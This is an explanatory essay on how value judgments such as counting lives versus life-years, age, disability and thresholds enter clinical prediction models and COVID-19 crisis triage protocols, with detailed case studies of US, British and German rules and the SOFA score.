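# Value judgments in models trained on clinical decisions: the case of crisis triage

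## What does it mean for a model to learn a value judgment?

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when a hospital cannot treat all of them at once, or at all. It ordinarily determines who waits in an emergency department, but in a crisis it can determine who gets the last ventilator. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments and hospitals wrote crisis standards of care, the official rules for allocating treatment when demand exceeds supply and staff cannot keep to normal standards. They often presented these rules as clinical, and critics challenged many of the rules over the weight given to age, disability and remaining years of life. Hospitals have also begun to sort patients with the help of statistical models fitted to the records of earlier patients. The people who made the decisions in those records had to judge both what was likely to happen and what mattered, and a model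 fitted to their decisions may reproduce both kinds of judgment.

Suppose two COVID-19 patients need a ventilator, but only one ventilator is free, and the patient who doesn't get it will die. Patient A has a 25% chance of surviving on the ventilator and can expect 11 more years of life if they survive. Patient B has a 21% chance and can expect 15 more years. In early 2021, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris gave this choice to 618 clinicians at a large American health system, and 63% chose A while 37% chose B (*Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, 2025).

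The four numbers are predictions that could be wrong, and the outcomes of enough similar patients would show it. But the clinicians had no reason to argue about them, because the scenario stipulated that they came from a computer's assessment of the patients' records. They still had to decide for themselves whether a better chance of saving someone outweighs a slightly worse chance of saving someone for longer, and follow-up data cannot answer that question.

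Decision analysis, a method that came into medicine in the 1950s, handles the two parts separately. It scores each available action by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if one takes action a, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome is. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe utilities as quantified value judgments, which doctors often express only indirectly. (Philosophers dispute whether facts and values always come apart this neatly.)

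If every life saved counts as 1 and every death as 0, the formula gives a score of 0.25 for giving the ventilator to A and 0.21 for giving it to B, so A ranks higher. If each year of life counts as 1, the scores are 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 for A and 0.21 × 15 = 3.15 for B, so B ranks higher even though the probabilities are the same. Anyone who thinks 15 further years are worth more than 0.25 / 0.21, or about 1.19, times as much as 11 should choose B. Someone who would rather toss a coin fits the formula less well, because that person cares about how the hospital chooses as well as who survives. The formula can include this preference only if the description of an outcome includes how it came about.

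### Contested values, errors and prejudices

A value judgment is contested when informed people still disagree about it after agreeing on the facts. The ventilator case is one example, and whether disability should affect triage is another. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which 763 UK residents chose between two patients who differed in a single respect, or tossed a coin. In three of the four scenarios about disability, roughly as many people tossed the coin as chose the patient with less disability or none. In the fourth, where one patient had a profound learning disability, 74% chose the patient without it. Depending on the scenario, 11% to 19% chose the patient with the greater disability.

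These answers match well-known ethical positions. A utilitarian wants the most health overall, an egalitarian wants equal treatment for equal need, and a prioritarian wants to help the worst off first. People can hold any of the three without being mistaken about medicine.

A factual error differs from a value judgment because better evidence would correct it. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021) examined the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) scores of 2,554 COVID-19 patients in the Yale-New Haven health system. The score gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, with more points for sicker patients. In their first 24 hours, 19% of Black patients scored 6 or higher, against 13% of white patients, yet 11% of the Black patients died in hospital, against 15% of the white patients. A protocol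 that used the score alone to predict death would have misjudged these groups, and even someone who cared only about the number of lives saved should want that fixed. But the fix may itself involve a value judgment. The Black patients were younger, with a median age of 62 against 75, so a more accurate forecast would probably have to include age, which is among the most disputed factors a triage rule can include.

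Prejudice here means a preference that nobody would defend once it was known. Heydari's team also asked clinicians which facts a rationing policy should consider. Nearly all accepted the chance of survival (96%) and life expectancy (91%), while only 2% accepted race and 1% accepted income. So if a model favoured richer patients, hardly anyone would argue against correcting it. Clinicians were more divided on age, which 77% would consider. What counts as prejudice can also depend on the setting. Only 4% of the clinicians would consider whether a patient lived in a poor neighbourhood, but it was one of the main considerations in a Pittsburgh policy for rationing the antiviral drug remdesivir.

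A recorded choice can mix all of these. Some of the 63-to-37 split over the ventilator probably reflects confusion more than conviction. When the researchers asked the clinicians to name their favourite rationing policy, 494 named one that clearly settled the case they had been given. Of those, 44% had picked the patient their own policy would have passed over.

### How developers fit a model

Most clinical prediction models are trained by supervised learning, which starts from a table of past cases. Each row describes one patient. Some columns, called features, record what staff knew at the time, such as age, blood pressure and the reason for the visit. Another column holds the label, the recorded answer that the model should reproduce, such as "died" or "admitted to intensive care".

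The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. To set them, developers choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the label. When the model outputs a probability p of death, a common loss is −ln p for a patient who died and −ln(1 − p) for one who survived. For a patient who died, a forecast of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a forecast of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3. A computer adjusts the numbers to make the total loss over all the rows as small as it can. The steps are the same whatever the label records, so using doctors' decisions as labels instead of deaths produces a predictor of doctors' decisions.

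A probability does not yet tell anyone what to do. For that somebody must set a decision threshold, the probability above which staff act. Take the choice of whether to send a patient to an emergency department, where p is the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Sending the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an unnecessary visit. Not sending the patient has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed emergency. The two are equal when

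p = cost of an unnecessary visit / (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency)

and above that point referral is the better choice. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, work through the numbers. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the unnecessary visit is ten times as bad, it is 10 in 11. Two clinicians who agree that a patient has a 30% chance of needing emergency care will act differently under these two rules, and neither has made a medical mistake. The threshold is the cost ratio in another notation.

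This idea has long existed in medicine as Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* restates in terms of expected utility. Physicians usually don't write down the harms they are weighing. *How do physicians decide to treat* notes that they often weigh them by intuition, and gives the example of a physician who prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat once a streptococcal infection seems likely enough.

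### Outcome models, imitation models and language models

An outcome model predicts what will happen to a patient, so it supplies the P in the formula and leaves U to somebody else. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that three American emergency departments use. From age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and a few other features, it estimates the probabilities of critical care (defined as death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. Thresholds then turn the probabilities into a recommended priority from 1 to 5, which the triage nurse can accept or override. Staff see patients at the top immediately and send many of those at the bottom to a fast track. But apart from death, every event the model predicts happens because a clinician decides on it, so even this outcome model is partly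 a model of decisions.

An imitation model is trained with human decisions as its labels. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to an action. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) gives a simple version for triage, a function that takes two patients and returns 1 or 2 depending on which of them a clinician should see first. Clinicians follow policies too, whether or not they could state them, and *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes theirs as the probability of each treatment given the patient's condition. Imitation means fitting the learned policy as closely as possible to the clinicians' policy.

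In *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department using machine learning*, Halwani, Merdad and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,125 records of children at a hospital in Jeddah to predict the urgency level on file for each child, on a five-level Canadian scale. They hoped to make triage less subjective, and their best model matched the recorded level 98.4% of the time. If staff judgments were subjective, a model that matches them this closely has kept most of the subjectivity, though it will at least treat identical inputs identically.

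Training a model to imitate decisions does not test whether those decisions worked. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes a hypothetical community of doctors who prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, based on cholesterol levels alone. A model trained to imitate them would learn to do the same, regardless of whether the statins benefited anyone's heart.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their values through a longer process. Developers first train them to predict the next word in very large collections of text, which contain many opinions about who deserves what. Yu's team explains that people then write example answers for the system to copy, and raters rank its outputs. The developers train a reward model on the rankings and use it to adjust the language model. The group of writers and raters can be small. About 40 contractors did this work for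 InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

For health questions, the raters may be doctors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had commented on outputs over 600,000 times, and that their feedback shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses, judging among other things whether each was "appropriately cautious". How much caution is appropriate depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a wasted visit. So the physicians were helping to set a threshold, even if none of them ever put a number on that comparison.

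### Where a value judgment can enter

Values would be easier to find in a model if its training data separated them from facts, but medical records seldom do. They usually record the action a clinician took, but not the probabilities and utilities that led to it. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* points out that electronic records cannot capture why clinicians order what they order. In *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, physicians could see that a patient's treatment had changed, but mostly could not find out why. Sometimes even the action is missing from the data. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026), which used data on children connected to machines that oxygenate the blood outside the body, had to infer clinicians' actions from jumps in the machines' settings.

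If a record shows only that patient A got the ventilator, we can't tell from it whether the doctor was counting lives or years. A doctor counting lives would choose A, but so would a doctor counting years who thought B would live for 12 more years rather than 15, because that lowers B's score to 2.52 and puts A ahead.

The claim to examine is therefore that values can enter a clinical model through its inputs, its label, the decisions it copies or its threshold, and that nothing in the output identifies them. How often this happens, and how much it changes who gets treated, are empirical questions.

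Choosing a model's inputs can involve a value judgment, though inputs look like the most neutral part of a model. Until 2021, guidelines recommended that the standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test include an adjustment for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate accurate, but hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, partly because it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended an equation without race that would balance performance against equity. Yu and colleagues use the case to show that aiming for accuracy above all is itself a value judgment.

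The choice of label is a judgment about which outcome counts. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* observes that cancer models may predict overall survival or survival without a recurrence, and that patients may not care equally about the two. In the ventilator case, a developer who picks "survived" as the label has sided with those who count lives. Ranking patients by that model's output will put A ahead of B no matter how many years B stands to gain.

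Thresholds can go entirely unstated. Yamin and colleagues asked language models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They compared the answers across 1,248 case descriptions to infer the cost ratio implied by each model's behavior. When the prompt gave no priorities, the ratio varied a good deal between models, and even within the same model depending on how much it reasoned before answering. A user who saw one recommendation could not have known the ratio behind it.

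Suppose someone fits an imitation model to the 618 clinicians' answers. Given the same two patients, it will return 63% for patient A. That figure is the share of the clinicians who preferred A, and the other 37% had the same facts. An outcome model could also return 63% for another patient, but its figure would be that patient's chance of leaving hospital alive.

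## What value judgments did crisis triage protocols contain?

A crisis triage protocol is a written policy that has to state which patients go first, and it often gives the reasons. Hospital records rarely show the probabilities and utilities behind a decision. Protocols are therefore the easiest place to find the value judgments that a model might later pick up from scores and decisions.

*Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), by the American physicians White and Lo, sets out a model policy that any hospital could download and adapt. UPMC, the partner health system of the University of Pittsburgh, where White works, announced in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* that hundreds of hospitals had adopted the policy or were doing so. The North Carolina Healthcare Association's *North Carolina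 Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources in a Pandemic* (2020) adapts the policy.

### The Pittsburgh policy, step by step

The policy gives the decision to a triage officer instead of the patient's own doctor. White and Lo explained that such decisions are "grounded in public health ethics, not clinical ethics". A treating doctor owes loyalty to one patient, whereas the triage officer is supposed to get the most benefit for all patients together. A family can appeal if the triage team added up the points wrongly, but not because they think the rules are unjust.

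Some older plans start with a list of conditions that bar a patient from a ventilator. White and Lo deliberately left out such a list. They thought it unfair, and unnecessary once patients are ranked, and they worried that the public would take it to mean that some groups are "not worth saving". Their plan therefore ranks everyone who would normally qualify for intensive care. But when a hospital has enough intensive care only for patients with 1 to 3 points, a patient with 8 points is no better off than one on an exclusion list.

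Fewer points mean higher priority. A SOFA score below 6 gives 1 point, 6 to 8 gives 2, 9 to 11 gives 3, and 12 or more gives 4. White and Lo labelled this step "save the most lives". It rests on the judgment that a ventilator should go to the patient it is most likely to save, rather than to whoever is sickest or arrived first. The bands add a smaller judgment by giving a patient with a SOFA score of 5 the same single point as a patient with a score of 0.

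Long-term illness adds more points. A major condition that shortens life adds 2, and one likely to kill the patient within a year adds 4. White and Lo's examples of the first include moderate dementia and a cancer with less than ten years' expected survival. These points are meant to help "save the most life-years". White and Lo considered counting only the patients who leave hospital alive "a thin conception" of doing good.

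The policy adds the two kinds of points together, so it sets how much surviving now counts relative to surviving later. A patient with a SOFA score of 2 and a cancer that doctors can only palliate gets 1 + 4 = 5 points. A patient with a SOFA score of 13 and no other illness gets 4 + 0 = 4 points, and so goes first despite being much sicker at the moment. No medical finding shows that a prognosis of under a year should outweigh the whole range of the SOFA score.

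Hospitals could sort patients into three colour groups instead of using the raw points, and White and Lo thought both methods reasonable. Scores of 4 and 5 both fall into the orange group, so these two patients would tie in a hospital that used colour groups, and the ventilator would go to the one in the younger age bracket.

The age brackets are 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. White and Lo favoured younger patients because they have had the least opportunity to live through life's stages. This reasoning gives priority to the worst off, which is a different principle from saving life-years, though both usually favour the same person. Age also affects the score earlier and less openly, since end-stage kidney disease adds only 2 penalty points for a patient under 75 but the full 4 for a patient over 75.

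People whose work supports acute care also get extra priority. White and Lo let hospitals either take points off these workers' scores or use their jobs as a tie-breaker, but insisted that the group include nurses and the staff who disinfect rooms as well as doctors. If patients still tie, the hospital holds a lottery that gives each of them an equal chance.

The triage team reassesses everyone on a ventilator. If others are waiting, it withdraws the ventilator from a patient who is clearly deteriorating, after telling the patient or the family. White and Lo reasoned that otherwise allocation would depend too much on who happened to fall ill first. Someone who believes that taking a ventilator away is worse than never offering it could reject this step while accepting all the others.

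White and Lo revised the policy on 22 April 2020, less than a month after its release, because of concerns that it violated anti-discrimination law (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, 2020). The University of Pittsburgh's later version, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), differs from the original at several steps.

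| Step | March 2020 | April 2021 | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | None | None | Everyone who normally qualifies deserves a place in the ranking |
| Survival to discharge | 1 to 4 points, by SOFA score | 1 to 4 points, by predicted risk of death | It is better to save more lives |
| Later survival | 2 points for major illness, 4 if death is likely within a year | 4 points if death is expected within a year, otherwise none | 2020: more years are better. 2021: years beyond the first don't count |
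| Essential workers | Points off or tie-breaker, as the hospital prefers | 1 point off | Society owes something to people who take risks for it (the 2021 reason) |
| Deprived neighbourhood | No effect | 1 point off | Triage should offset unjust disadvantage |
| Age | Tie-breaker, by bracket | Tie-breaker, if the difference is large | People who have lived least are worst off |
| Remaining ties | Lottery | Lottery | Equal chances |
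| Reassessment | Withdrawal if the patient deteriorates and others wait | The same, with longer trials for some disabled patients | Having the ventilator already gives only a limited claim to it |

Some of the changes had factual grounds. The University of Pittsburgh now preferred another severity score, LAPS2, because evidence suggested that it predicted death better than SOFA and was less skewed by race. But no medical discovery led the university to rank a patient with 3 years to live equal to one with 30. It said that counting years is unfair to people whose lives are shorter because of a disability or social inequality. It also said that it added the points for essential workers and poor neighbourhoods because COVID-19 had disproportionately affected disadvantaged groups.

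Under the 2021 table, Patient A from Heydari's survey gets 3 points for a 75% risk of death. Patient B gets 4, because a 79% risk falls just inside the worst band. A therefore gets the ventilator, and B's four extra years of life expectancy are not counted. If B lived in a sufficiently deprived neighbourhood, the two would tie at 3 points, and the ventilator would go to the younger patient if their ages differed enough.

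A patient with moderate dementia but a mild acute illness would have had 3 points under the first policy and would probably have 1 under the second. Developers who pooled priority scores from both periods would train a model on two different answers to the same ethical question.

### The same patients under different protocols

New York State's 2015 guideline excludes patients who would die almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, ranks the rest by SOFA score, and does not factor in long-term survival.

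American hospitals largely avoided having to use their crisis rules during the pandemic, so comparisons between the rules come from applying them to old records. Wunsch and colleagues ranked 40,439 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015, all for patients who received a ventilator, under New York's guideline and under White and Lo's original. New York's guideline put 8.9% of admissions in the lowest priority group, and White and Lo's put 4.3% there. Only 655 admissions were in the lowest group under both, which is 14% of the 4,695 that at least one guideline put there. Another 1,434 were in New York's lowest group and White and Lo's highest. Agreement between the two guidelines was 0.20 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

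These patients had all been ventilated in normal times, so the team could also check their outcomes. In New York's lowest-priority group 39% left hospital alive, compared with 56% in White and Lo's. One would expect a gap in that direction, because White and Lo's rule counts later survival and so will sometimes put last people who would probably have survived the acute illness. New York's rule is meant to avoid this.

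Some of the disagreement has causes other than ethics. New York's published table had no category for a SOFA score of exactly 7, so Wunsch's team chose to put those patients in the highest group. The team also had to approximate several of the listed illnesses from incomplete records, and agreement might have been higher among patients with COVID-19. But the two guidelines also differ in their stated aims, which cleaner data would not change.

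Reassessment mattered nearly as much as the first ranking. Under New York's rule, 3,612 admissions started in the lowest group. Another 1,193 would have dropped into it at 48 hours and 1,862 more at 120 hours. In a severe shortage, the patients who dropped could have lost a ventilator they were already using.

Protocols also differ in how often they leave the choice to chance. Researchers drew random groups of five from 64 intensive care patients at one American hospital and used each state's first COVID-19 rules to choose one patient from each group. New York's rules settled 1% of these choices without a lottery, Maryland's 57% and Colorado's 88%. The percentages are rough because there were so few patients, but the gap comes from differences in the rules. New York sorts patients into three broad bands and uses age only to favour children, while the other two states add points for illness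 and have several age brackets. A rule that sends 99 choices in 100 to a lottery is nearly useless for getting the best outcome, but an egalitarian might think it works well because it stops small differences in prognosis from deciding who dies.

### What American civil rights complaints changed

Alabama had one of the bluntest exclusion lists. The state's *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010) excluded patients with end-stage organ failure from ventilators, including anyone on dialysis. It listed people with "severe or profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia as "unlikely candidates". If the shortage got worse, hospitals would take ventilators away from patients with the listed conditions, and could then add limits based on age.

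A prediction about survival can't explain all of this. Someone with a lifelong intellectual disability may have a good chance of recovering from pneumonia. But the authors also wanted staff to consider whether survival would bring a "functional recovery", and how patients had functioned socially, intellectually and professionally before the illness. By that standard, a life with a severe disability counts for less. The authors seem to have been uneasy about this, since they acknowledge in the same paragraph that people with significant neurological impairments can live "productive happy lives".

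On 24 March 2020 two disability organisations complained to the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program* records. HHS announced a resolution on 8 April, in *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). Alabama had issued new guidelines that February, but the old criteria were still on some state web pages and it was unclear whether they still applied. The state agreed to take them down, to announce that they were not in effect, and to keep similar disability provisions and categorical age cut-offs out of future guidelines. HHS closed the case without finding liability, so it never formally decided whether the criteria were illegal.

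On 22 April the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program (2020) asked the governor to go further, by adjusting SOFA scoring for people with particular disabilities and promising that nobody who regularly used a ventilator would have it taken away. Both requests appeared in later settlements with other states.

Pennsylvania's first guidelines assigned points for illness the same way White and Lo's did. After a complaint on 3 April, the state removed the criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities, and it required an individual assessment of each patient, as HHS reported on 16 April in *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020).

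Tennessee went further. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee* (26 June 2020), the state dropped long-term life expectancy and told providers to consider only the risk of imminent death. It also barred hospitals from penalizing patients for the extra time or resources they might need because of age or disability. It required adjustments to the short-term survival score where a disability would distort it. SOFA, for example, includes a coma scale that gives credit for speech, so a person who has never been able to speak can look sicker than they are. The Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* describes Tennessee as the first state to explicitly eliminate longer-term survival as a consideration.

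The new plan still ranked patients by their chance of short-term survival. Patients could keep a personal ventilator they brought with them, but according to a news report archived by News Sniffer, both the old and new plans let hospitals remove other ventilators from patients who weren't improving, with or without consent.

Utah made much the same changes that August and also banned blanket do-not-resuscitate policies, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah* (2020). Justice in Aging (2020) had objected in July to plans in Arizona and North Texas, partly because they might bring quality-of-life judgments and unconscious bias into triage. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) lists a federal intervention in Arizona on 25 May 2021.

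Roger Severino, director of the HHS civil rights office, said in the Pennsylvania case that triage decisions must rest on "objective and individualized evidence". That standard rules out stereotypes but doesn't settle which objective facts should count. Life expectancy can be as objective as the risk of dying this week, and most of the clinicians in Heydari's survey would have considered it. Tennessee and Utah removed it from their protocols for an ethical reason, that using it was unfair to disabled people, and many clinicians evidently didn't share that view.

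Massachusetts's triage guidance put a disputed value judgment in clinical wording. The state revised the guidance twice in 2020 after comments from advocates for disabled people, older adults and communities of color. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) requires criteria based on "biological factors related only to the likelihood and magnitude of benefit". Likelihood is a prediction, but judging magnitude requires deciding whether thirty more years of life are a greater benefit than three for the purpose of allocating a ventilator. That question was the one in dispute, and it can't be settled with biological facts.

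### A frailty score in Britain

The British dispute concerned a score that clinicians already used. In March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, told hospitals to assess all adults for frailty on admission, regardless of age. NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) recommended the Clinical Frailty Scale, which rates how fit people are and how much help they need in daily life. NICE's flowchart separated patients who scored below 5 and wanted critical care from patients who scored 5 or more, whose branch was marked "more frail".

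An 85-year-old who has begun to need help with washing and dressing may well be in failing health, yet would end up on the same branch as a 30-year-old with cerebral palsy who has needed that help since childhood and is in no particular danger. The National Autistic Society wrote to NICE on 23 March, and Chrisp (2020), who directed NICE's guideline centre, replied that it would issue an amendment as soon as possible. Lintern (2020) reported in *The Independent* that NICE had also faced a threat of legal action.

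On 25 March NICE changed the text to say that clinicians should use the scale only as part of a wider assessment, and not at all for younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism. NHS England and NHS Improvement (2020) passed on the change in a letter, adding that a learning disability or Down's syndrome should never be a reason for a do-not-resuscitate order.

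Much of this corrected a factual error, since the score made some people seem nearer death than they were. But the scale and the dividing line at 5 still applied to patients over 65 without such a disability, as the amended flowchart in Hempsons' *Coronavirus and Critical Care* (2020) shows. The learning disability charity Mencap (2020) summed up the new rule as never using the scale for anyone under 65. The guideline had originally called for assessing everyone irrespective of age, but the changes that removed a disadvantage to disabled people also introduced an age threshold.

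### Germany's triage law

Germany tried to settle the matter by statute. People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they lacked protection if intensive care ran short, and on 16 December 2021 the court ruled that the legislature had to act. In December 2022, parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress's legal summary *Germany* (2025) sets out its terms. When a communicable disease at least partly caused a shortage, doctors could choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival. They could not consider disability, age or frailty as such. Two doctors with experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

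The law also forbade doctors to take treatment away from one patient to give it to another. The German legislature and the Pittsburgh authors, White and Lo, both wanted to save the most lives among patients who arrive together, but they held opposite views on patients who arrive at different times. In Germany, a patient who already had the bed would keep it, even if someone with far better prospects arrived an hour later. White and Lo wanted to reduce the influence of that kind of timing.

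Doctors challenged the law, and the court annulled it in an order published on 4 November 2025, with two of the eight judges dissenting. The judges rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience as too general. They agreed that the law restricted the freedom to practise medicine, and held that the federal parliament had no power to impose this restriction because the subject belongs to the sixteen states. The court therefore did not decide whether short-term survival is the right criterion. The annulment applies retroactively, but the 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands.

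That left a duty but no rule for carrying it out. Two days later, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen) called on the states to agree on uniform rules so that survival would not depend on where a person lives. In early December, a member of Berlin's parliament asked what was happening. According to the reply in Wahlen's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), the states were still discussing whether and how to act together, and Berlin's government could not name any agreed content. No state law seems to have followed by December 2026.

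### The case for written rules, and the objections

Defenders of protocols argue that if ten patients need ventilators and there are only eight, somebody will have to choose, and without a rule it will probably be a tired doctor at the bedside whose reasons nobody can check. White and Lo wanted a separate triage team to make decisions more objective and to spare clinicians a conflict between duties. The disputes of 2020 partly support the defenders. Advocates could object to Alabama's treatment of intellectual disability because the state had put it in writing, whereas an unstated habit among individual doctors would have given them almost nothing to file a complaint against.

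Defenders can also point out that saving the most lives has support well beyond utilitarianism. The University of Pittsburgh argues that each person has an equal claim on society to protect them from premature death, and that if society can't meet all of these claims, it should meet as many as it can. Nearly all the clinicians in Heydari's survey accepted the chance of survival as a criterion. White and Lo cite public consultations in which people supported the more disputed preference for the young.

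Even the life-years criterion began as an attempt to make triage fairer. *Who Should Receive Life Support During a Public Health Emergency?* (White, Katz and colleagues, 2009) criticised existing recommendations as narrowly utilitarian because they looked mainly at survival to discharge and excluded groups such as the elderly and people with functional impairments. It proposed a broader set of principles instead.

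Disability advocates reply that considering life expectancy brings the exclusion back in another form. A rule that counts years lowers a person's chance of getting a ventilator if they have a condition that shortens life, even when they are as likely as anyone to survive the acute illness. A consistent utilitarian can accept this result, because the alternative would lose more years of life. Someone who thinks that each person has an equal claim to go on living, however long they have left, will see it as discrimination.

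Egalitarians can make the same objection to ranking patients by short-term survival. The University of Pittsburgh concedes that ranking by survival alone would probably deny care disproportionately to poor people and people of color, who tend to arrive sicker because of conditions that society could have prevented. Its remedy is to take one point off the triage score. A more radical remedy is a lottery among everyone who could benefit. Many people in Wilkinson's survey chose to toss a coin, which suggests that the idea has some appeal.

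Choosing between patients by lottery saves fewer lives on average than always choosing the one with the better chance of survival, and the loss grows with the difference between their chances. If one patient has a 25% chance and the other 21%, a coin toss gives an average chance of 23%, so one fewer life is saved in every 50 such choices. If the chances are 80% and 20%, the toss averages 50%, and the loss rises to three lives in every ten choices. It seems reasonable to accept the first loss for the sake of equal treatment and to reject the second, but someone then has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

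Regulators favoured replacing lists of diagnoses with individual assessment, which protects people from blanket judgments but also gives clinicians back the discretion that the protocols were supposed to limit. Wunsch's team tested White and Lo's original policy partly because the revised one was hard to put into practice, and they noted that Colorado, which had built on the revision, resorted to specific diagnoses. In the 2021 Pittsburgh policy, the largest single penalty, 4 points, depends on a clinician's individual judgment that a patient will die within a year, and the policy deliberately includes no list of conditions. Anyone who later trains a model on those scores will see the 4 points but may not see how the clinician arrived at them.

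## Is a severity score a clinical fact?

Anyone who wants an objective input for a triage rule or model is likely to pick the SOFA score. American crisis protocols relied on it heavily, and it is calculated from laboratory tests, bedside observations and drug charts. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) reports that the records system at Yale-New Haven calculated the score for every admitted patient every four hours. The score's inputs are facts about the patient, but a committee that did not have triage in mind chose the rule for combining them into one number.

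European intensive care specialists drew up the SOFA score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it two years later (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*). They wanted to describe how organ failure develops over time. The specialists did not design the score to predict who would die, although they accepted that any such score would be associated with death (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019, *The SOFA score*). The points rested on expert consensus, and the first tests used small groups of patients (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*).

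### How the points add up

To score a patient, staff take the worst value for each organ system over 24 hours, look up the points, and add the six numbers. A normal result gives 0. Lambden's team sets out the rest of the original scale:

| Organ system and measure | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in | Under 400 | Under 300 | Under 200, with breathing support | Under 100, with breathing support |
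| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | Under 6 |
| Circulation: mean blood pressure, or drugs that support it (µg per kg per minute) | Pressure under 70 mmHg | Dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | Dopamine above 5, or adrenaline or noradrenaline up to 0.1 | Dopamine above 15, or adrenaline or noradrenaline above 0.1 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | Above 12 |
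| Clotting: platelets (thousands per µL) | Under 150 | Under 100 | Under 50 | Under 20 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 ml of urine a day | Above 5.0, or under 200 ml of urine a day |

Adding up the rows gives a point from any organ the same weight. Someone in a deep coma with no other problem scores 4, and so does someone with slightly abnormal results in four organs. A statistician who wanted to predict death would estimate each organ's weight from the data.

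The rows for the lungs and the circulation also record what staff did. A patient with an oxygen ratio of 90 gets 2 points without breathing support and 4 once staff start it, even if the blood test result stays the same. In the circulation row, dobutamine gives 2 points, while even a small dose of noradrenaline gives 3. Yu and Sun report in their review that the share of patients with exactly 2 circulation points fell after noradrenaline became the first-choice drug, from about 2008. The change of drug could have caused this even if patients were no sicker. A model that takes SOFA as an input therefore also takes in some treatment decisions, even if its developers never meant it to imitate clinicians.

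Tests that staff didn't order also affect the score, because a missing result usually counts as normal. That can make a badly documented patient look healthy. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, found that 31% of the patients in the top priority group on the day of intubation lacked three or more of the six organ scores. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the lowest group.

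The kidney row relies mainly on creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The score is the same whether the level rose yesterday or ten years ago. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has 4 points from other organs and a creatinine level that has been 2.5 for years because of chronic kidney disease. The kidneys add 2 points, for a total of 6. White and Lo's Pittsburgh policy put scores below 6 in its best band and scores of 6 to 8 in the next, so the old kidney disease moves this patient down a band. If there are only enough ventilators for the best band, the patient goes without one because of those 2 points.

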